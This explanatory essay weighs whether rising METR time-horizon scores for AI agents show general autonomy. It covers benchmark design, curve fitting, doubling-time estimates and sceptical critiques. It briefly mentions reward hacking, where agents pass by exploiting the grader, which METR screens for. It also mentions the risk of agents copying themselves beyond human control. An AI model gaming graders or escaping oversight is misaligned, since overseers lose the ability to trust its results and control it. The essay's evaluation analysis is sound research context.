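# Whether benchmark progress by AI agents shows general autonomy

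## How AI agents are tested and what a time horizon is

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, that works through a task in many steps. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Agents write software, analyse data, look for security holes and run machine-learning experiments. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. The best-known measure for agents comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed describing an agent by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a skilled human. They called this length the time horizon and found that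 it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

People who accept these measurements still disagree about whether an agent that passes such tests could also pursue a goal unaided in other fields, where nobody has spelled out the instructions and no program marks the answer. Kwa and colleagues thought that an agent able to do month-long software tasks might well be capable in general, because AI performance in different areas has tended to rise together. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often go further and imply that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replied that the chart measures benchmark performance, and that the tasks agents manage in real work are far shorter, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google. Others suspect that the tests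 miss abilities that agents already have. Kwa and colleagues treated their results as a lower bound because they had spent only limited effort on getting the best out of each model.

Risk assessors follow the question because an agent that could complete long projects alone might also develop weapons, or copy itself and operate outside human control. Many leading AI developers have also committed to choosing safeguards based on what tests show their models can do, so misreading a test can lead to the wrong safeguards.

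### From instructions to a grade

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, makes it an agent by giving it tools, a memory of what has happened so far and a loop in which to act. In the basic scaffold that METR used for most models in the 2025 study, the model writes one command in Python, a programming language, or Bash, a language for operating a computer by typed commands. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a usage limit. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents that work through typed commands, calls them "terminal agents".

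A benchmark result always reflects both the model and its scaffold, and scaffolds differ considerably. OpenAI's o1 had trouble using tools, so METR ran it in a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, the model drafts a plan, writes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average score.

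In METR's munge_data task, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, the agent receives written instructions and some example files, and must write a Python script that converts data from one format into another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the agent must infer them from the examples. A sensible agent would open those files, draft a script, run it, compare the output with the examples and fix any errors. After the agent submits the script, code in the test environment automatically computes a score between 0 and 1. For tasks that allow partial success, METR sets a passing mark. The rest of the calculation uses only pass or fail.

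Other benchmarks have much the same parts. Terminal-Bench is a widely used set of 89 tasks, such as compiling code, configuring systems and training models. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has four parts: a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, automated tests that check the result, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

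Researchers call a task verifiable if a program can check its result quickly and clearly. Testing agents on such tasks is cheap and repeatable, but the answers must be in a form that a program can read. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves less room for open-ended work and for judgement about what is worth doing. A single mistake has serious consequences in very few of their tasks, none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

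### Training on verifiable tasks

An automatic check is useful in training too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. This requires no written model answers, so the model can practise on as many tasks as the developer can reliably check. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, named programming and mathematics as natural targets for this reason. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, the example given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers therefore train models on the same kind of task that METR uses to test them. A rising score may reflect a general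 skill at long work built up through practice, or only practice at work that can be checked automatically. Kwa and colleagues thought that such training might explain the faster growth they saw from 2024 on, but left open whether it would continue to produce gains or had produced only the easiest ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks get harder by posing questions that fewer people can answer, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a competent person. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 study, explained the reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models could already solve mathematical olympiad problems that defeat nearly everyone, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said that agents seemed to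 lack the ability to string many actions together more than the skill or knowledge for any single one. The time a person needs is a rough proxy for the number of actions. It also puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours on one scale, so a single chart can compare GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, with models released years later.

The tasks come from three collections.

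| Collection | Tasks in the 2025 study | Tasks in version 1.1 (2026) | Human time per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
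| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Make a model-training script run faster without changing its behaviour |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and models from before 2023 failed nearly all of those. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Rein told AXRP that METR concentrates on software because the risks that worry it most involve these fields, developers put most of their effort there, and results are easier to check. He granted that this choice can make AI look more capable than it is in other fields. METR keeps most of the tasks private to keep them out of models' training data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since extended the tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, according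 to Newsroom America.

Next, METR needs to know how long each task takes people. The timings it collects are called human baselines. For HCAST, it hired professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average, and had them work in the same environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR's own employees timed the SWAA tasks, where a few seconds of overhead would distort the measurement. The 2025 study drew on more than 800 human attempts lasting a total of 2,529 hours.

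A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. METR prefers the geometric mean because it gives less weight to people who take many times longer than others. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable baseline. For RE-Bench, METR instead gave people eight hours to reach the best score they could, so it counts each task as eight hours long and uses the average human score as the passing mark.

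METR staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability, as part of what researchers call elicitation. The agent then attempts every task in the main set several times, because it can pass a task once and fail it on the next try. The 2025 study used eight runs per task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its running results, gives six. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Software and staff then search the records for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Human reviewers decide which suspicious runs to re-score.

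At this point every task has a length, and the agent has a pass rate on each. Pass rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the fall with an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the predicted chance that the agent passes a task of human length t, and h and b are two numbers that METR fits separately for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, and so is any power of it, so P(t) is 1/2 and h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply the curve falls. With a large b, the agent passes nearly every task shorter than h and fails nearly every longer one, while with a small b, its chance of passing declines gradually as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ(b(log h − log t)), where σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

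METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks. To estimate the margin of error, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time. METR says the resulting interval often runs from about half the estimate to about double it.

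A coin-flip chance of success is a low bar for most purposes, and the same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p. Set P(t) equal to p and solve for t:

1/p = 1 + (t/h)^b

(t/h)^b = 1/p − 1

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose an agent has h = 16 hours and b = 0.5. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. The exponent 1/b is 2, and 0.25 squared is 1/16. Sixteen hours times 1/16 is one hour, so the agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. The slope matters a great deal here, as a comparison with a steeper curve makes plain:

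| Success rate required | Horizon with h = 16 hours, b = 0.5 | Horizon with h = 16 hours, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 90% | 12 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |

In the 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a value of b between roughly 0.8 and 1. The bottom row is calculated, not measured. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

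METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that it has too few hard tasks left to tell strong models apart, and METR marks time horizons above 16 hours on that version as unreliable. Equal steps along the scale also don't add equal difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

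### What the number does not mean

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a typical time horizon: Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. The five hours measure how long the engineer would take, not how long the model can run unattended or how long it takes to do the task. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build gradually.

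"Half the time" is an average across tasks of a given length, which the agent may pass always, sometimes or never. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

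A two-hour horizon describes the tasks in METR's collection, not all intellectual work that takes two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the task times come from people who had never seen the project before, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire or an outside contractor than to one by someone who knows the code. METR adds that most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

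## The view that the trend shows growing autonomy

People who read METR's chart as a sign of growing autonomy rely on how fast time horizons have risen, not on any one model's horizon. Their claim has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that agents are improving at software and research tasks at about the rate METR measures. The strong version is that this rate also measures general autonomy, so agents that can carry out long projects of most kinds alone should follow within years. Kwa and colleagues defend the modest version and treat the strong one as a possibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027, come much closer to the strong version. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, falls somewhere in between.

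### The argument from the trend

GPT-2's time horizon was about 2 seconds. By April 2025, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes, or 3,300 times as long, which is nearly twelve doublings in six years. The usual margin of error, a factor of about two in each direction, is small compared with that increase. Thomas Kwa, one of the study's lead authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope is much the same. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and found that an exponential fit the data much better than either.

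A constant error in the human times would leave the growth rate alone too. Suppose people really need only a tenth of the recorded time for every task. Every horizon is then ten times too long, and on a scale that counts doublings, each one drops by the same amount:

log₂(h/10) = log₂ h − 3.3

If the chart overstated every horizon about tenfold, the trend would keep the same slope, but agents would reach each horizon 3.3 doublings later, or about 23 months at seven months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues concluded that even with an error this large, agents that can do days or weeks of software work would arrive within ten years.

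An error in the human times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, but probably not by much. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about thirteen doublings. If the recorded times were correct for the shortest tasks but rose gradually to twice the true time for the longest, the measured growth would be about 8% too fast. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had set the times for the harder tasks, which may have biased the results.

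Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 is a bigger problem for the argument, because a small gain in ability can quickly raise a model's horizon across that range. The finding explains less of the growth since o3, because horizons throughout that period have been well above 30 minutes, where each doubling of human time adds a roughly equal amount of difficulty.

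Longer horizons are stronger evidence of autonomy if long tasks require abilities that short ones don't. A person who works on something for eight hours has to plan, choose tools, notice mistakes and recover from them. Kwa and colleagues looked for these abilities by reading 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2, which is fairly direct evidence of better recovery from errors. However, poor planning or tool choice accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's, and the number of runs abandoned too early rose from 8 to 16. Since o1 was failing at harder tasks, these figures don't show that it planned worse, but they don't show much improvement either.

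The same researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their success on both groups rose at a similar rate, and the researchers saw no plateau on the messier tasks. This supports the trend, though a program could score even the messier tasks.

Other datasets show similar growth. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in public software projects, Kwa and colleagues found horizons doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. Part of that difference may be an artefact of the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than those estimates on the easiest tasks. If the estimates for easy tasks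 are too low, weaker models look worse than they are and the growth looks steeper.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. Some of them publish only an overall score, which is not enough to fit both parameters of the logistic curve, so METR borrowed the slope from its own tasks and solved for the horizon. Horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

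Tesla's self-driving software was the exception on speed, taking about 20 months per doubling. It was also the only series not drawn from a benchmark. One case proves little, but METR itself expected benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and thought people might tend to build them where progress is likely. Similar slopes across nine benchmarks are therefore weaker support than nine independent samples of human work would be.

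If growth continues, agents will reach tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this milestone partly because Richard Ngo, a writer on AI, had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month could write large applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn how a workplace operates as they do.

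Cotra suggests that work might stop getting harder beyond a certain length because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can split up a month-long project fairly well. Cotra describes many large software projects as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". At the extreme, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Still, Cotra thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

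### How the doubling time has changed

In their 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues estimated a long-run doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon at 80% success doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. The newest models were already above the long-run trend, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025, which was based on seven models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Greenblatt thought progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

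Version 1.1 of METR's task collection, released in January 2026, made the acceleration clearer. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the release, gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for those from 2025 alone. According to the post, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure from Epoch AI, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The faster growth is therefore less likely to have come only from METR's choice of tasks.

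By then METR was running out of hard tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks, TH2. Newsroom America reports that some of them depend on judgement and proved difficult for the models. Across the version 1.1 and TH2 tasks, the doubling time was about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the same figure and adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Both articles give the original chart's doubling time as four months, but its headline figure was seven.

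| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to date | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, on version 1.1 | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, on version 1.1 | 2025 only | 3 months | 16 times |
| Faisal, on the November 2026 update | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

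The last column is calculated from the doubling times. Small differences in doubling time have a large effect over a year, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on a trend fitted to a few recent models.

Horizon estimates for individual models are even less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the low end of that second interval to the high end would take more than a year. The intervals are this wide because the collection had few very long tasks left, and the human times for many of those were guesses.

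Cotra points to the task results behind the 12-hour figure rather than taking the figure literally. The collection had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also produced a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the projects unusually well specified, but they suggest that the long time horizons are not just a product of curve fitting.

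*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027 because developers could not keep increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of this slowdown yet. One reader commented on the post that horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3. If so, agents' ability to do long tasks occasionally has grown faster than their ability to do them reliably. METR, however, describes the trends at the two success rates as very similar.

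### What an author of the study still stands by

Kwa's note for METR is the clearest statement of the modest claim. Kwa stood by the long-run trend on software and research tasks, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by the extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030. He did not stand by precise figures for particular models, and had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, as Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, had pointed out. If METR's guesses for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, the acceleration in 2025 could be larger or smaller than it looks.

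Kwa also rejects several conclusions that readers draw from the chart. A long time horizon in software does not imply a long one in other domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Kwa adds that "doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation", because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take a person longer.

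Horizons of months or years are also hard to interpret, because most projects of that length require people to work together, while every task in METR's collection is self-contained. It is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone. Kwa sees no right answer, because none of the tasks involves interacting with a person.

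### From software tasks to general autonomy

Some readers go well beyond these conclusions. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists use the chart to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most of what a skilled person can, is close. Transformer reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

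One argument for expecting even faster growth is that AGI would have an infinite horizon. It could do any human task, however long, so there would be no length at which its success rate fell to half. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if AGI is coming, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up. The past trend can't settle which assumption about this is right, and changing that assumption alone can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

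By November 2026, the strongest versions of the claim relied mainly on other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI speeding up the company's own research. The AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), named this assessment as the biggest single reason for its new forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw "no clear bottlenecks in the way" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Cotra also thought that Anthropic had probably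 crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

This argument does not require time horizons to measure autonomy in every field, only that agents become good enough at AI research to develop the abilities they still lack. But research may depend on whichever skills are slowest to improve, and METR had little data on fields where horizons are short. Outsiders can't fully resolve this from the assessment of Anthropic, because its public evidence centres on an index of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz accepts that released models alone could show a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace; the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

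## The view that the gains are narrow

Sceptics can accept that agents have improved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of language models, calls Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "a real advance". Sceptics dispute what the improvement shows. Some think METR's chart gives almost no information about future AI. Others accept that horizons on METR's tasks are growing fast, but deny that this amounts to growing general autonomy.

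### Doubts about the trend itself

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis (2025) praised METR's tasks but thought the chart's vertical axis "simply doesn't make much sense", because how long a task takes people depends on more than how hard it is for an AI. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes people longer when the passage is longer. They suspected that someone could build two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would pass half of each. Its four-minute horizon would then reflect the choice of tasks.

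This is a good argument against a single horizon for all work. Within METR's collection, however, the time a task takes humans does help to predict whether agents will fail it. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty rose steadily with human time outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, which would not happen if human time were an arbitrary measure.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, raises a more technical doubt. It recovers the steady doubling from each model's overall pass rate, without using data on which tasks the model passed. Suppose, for simplicity, that task lengths are spread evenly over 16 doublings, from one second to about 18 hours, so that each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks. An agent that passes every task below its horizon and fails every task above it then needs to pass only another 6% of the tasks to double its horizon. One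 commenter gave the real scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, a nine-point gain that appears on METR's chart as roughly a tripling of the horizon.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give the same exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to steadily rising scores on tasks whose lengths are spread over a logarithmic scale. This doesn't make the growth an illusion, since adding hundreds of short tasks would raise every model's score but barely change the length at which it starts to fail. But because the horizon is measured in human time, a doubling is impressive only if tasks that take people twice as long are much more demanding.

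By May 2026, Marcus was making a different argument. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he assumed for the sake of argument that METR had drawn the graph carefully, but objected to what readers inferred from it.

### Six claims that can fail separately

The case against that inference combines several claims, and each predicts something different.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true |
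|---|---|
| Benchmark builders choose tasks that a program can grade | Agents do much worse on work that experts judge, and improve more slowly there |
| Developers train models on the same kind of task | Skills that nobody trains for improve little, and growth slows when developers can no longer expand this training |
| Models have seen some answers or exploited the grader | Scores drop on new, private tasks with careful checks for cheating |
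| The skill is specific to software | Horizons in other fields grow much more slowly |
| Success depends on scaffolds that people tuned | Newer models lose most of their lead when old and new models use the same simple scaffold |
| Passing half the time is not autonomy | Horizons at 95% or 99% success grow more slowly than those at 50% |

The first claim is about which tasks benchmarks include. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on one another, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. Benchmarks mostly leave such tasks out. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, adds that METR chose tasks an agent could complete by editing text, without images and with little background knowledge.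 METR's human testers worked under the same restrictions, without the familiarity people have with their own jobs. Cost also favours short tasks. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. However, success on METR's messier tasks has risen about as fast as on its tidier ones, though a program scored both.

Training makes the selection problem worse. Marcus and Davis suspected that developers had created a lot of extra training data aimed at software benchmarks. *How to game the METR plot* likewise says that the chart measures exactly what developers are working on. But practice can produce real skill, so this is mainly an objection to extending the trend to fields where models get little practice. If the claim is right, progress should also slow eventually, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

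The claim about leaked or gamed answers applies less easily to METR's results than to public benchmarks, because METR keeps most of its tasks private and re-scores runs in which an agent cheated. METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, though, so a developer could still train on close imitations, even by accident. Growth stayed fast when METR added new tasks in November 2026, which is some evidence that leaks don't explain most of the trend. But METR's figure combines old and new tasks, so it could hide a weaker result on the new ones.

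Marcus's example of a skill outside software is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. A 16-hour horizon in programming doesn't show whether an agent can do that. The main evidence against the narrow view is METR's study of nine other benchmarks, from which one reader of Transformer concluded that critics who expected no such trend outside software were probably wrong. But benchmarks in other fields also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. tuesdaybornwhale thinks much depends on whether "coding is all you need", because agents could gain the other skills by automating AI research. Software results alone can't show that this will work.

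Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses (scaffolds) rather than to larger models. If that is right, people may have to build new tools before agents can make similar gains in other fields. However, METR ran most models in its 2025 study in the same basic scaffold, so better scaffolds can't explain most of the growth it found.

### The reliability objection

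Marcus argues that the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address. Readers had worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 16 hours, had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly all its tasks. Marcus replied that plenty of room remained at 80% success, and more at 95%.

Errors also accumulate when nobody checks the work. Suppose a project needs five tasks in a row to succeed and failures are independent. An agent that passes each task half the time will finish about 3% of such projects. At 80% per task it finishes 33%, and at 99% it finishes 95%. The same agent looks much better when a person checks each result, but it is then working less autonomously. One reader of Marcus noted that developers can keep the successes and discard the rest, whereas a company that sends the output straight to customers can't.

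The existing data suggest that agents do become reliable, but with a delay. Agents would reach any given task length at 80% success about 8 to 10 months later than at 50%, assuming the 2025 gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons and a doubling time of four months for both. For 99% success, METR's curve with a slope of 1 implies a delay of a little over two years. But METR has not measured horizons at that level, and Marcus argues that nobody knows whether the trend holds there. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan were in a group that proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind.

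Marcus also predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, accept that AI is progressing rapidly but not that the progress is general. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They expected AI's largest economic effects to take decades, because there are separate limits on how fast people can invent methods, build products with them and adopt those products.

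Benchmarks measure progress in methods, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought people often mistook for progress in applications. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. They thought this was very weak evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are harder to test. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matched each stage after methods with a different kind of evidence: studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys of early adoption, and economic statistics once organisations have adapted.

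Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they also see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", and expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. Only the chasm concerns what agents can do. Institutions would slow AI's effects even if agents could do everything, so slow adoption is weak evidence that agents' skills are narrow. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials.

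Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues base their claim of a chasm on what they call shadow evaluations. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' original authors to review the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or in their training data. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from the journal Nature, the system used Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering well. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

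The agents had promising ideas but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When their own AI reviewers found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something new. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample and that their known position on AI could have influenced the work. They also acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. Some experts told Nature that a stricter scaffold would fix part of the problem. If so, the result partly reflects how people set up the agent, as sceptics also say of good scores.

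A larger test had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) gave nine agents research directions from scientists at US national laboratories, who had also listed conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet. None of the agents' 135 papers met all of them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that agents trying to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a recent method invented by people. The agents fell short even though the improvement was measurable, so coming up with a new idea may be as much of an obstacle as the lack of an automatic grade.

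These results are evidence of a gap, but showing that it is growing requires measurements over time, and the few that exist are mixed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, but that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. These findings suggest that agents are improving at some open-ended work, and nobody has shown that they are falling further behind on the rest. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such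 tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Bottlenecks and the pace of change

Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why a remaining weakness could matter so much. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by this factor:

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Making half of the work a hundred times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only about 2, and doing the same for 90% of it gives a factor of about 9. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore possible even if half of the research still moves at its old speed. AI beginning to take over the whole process could also produce that pace, so the estimate alone can't establish whether the gains are narrow.

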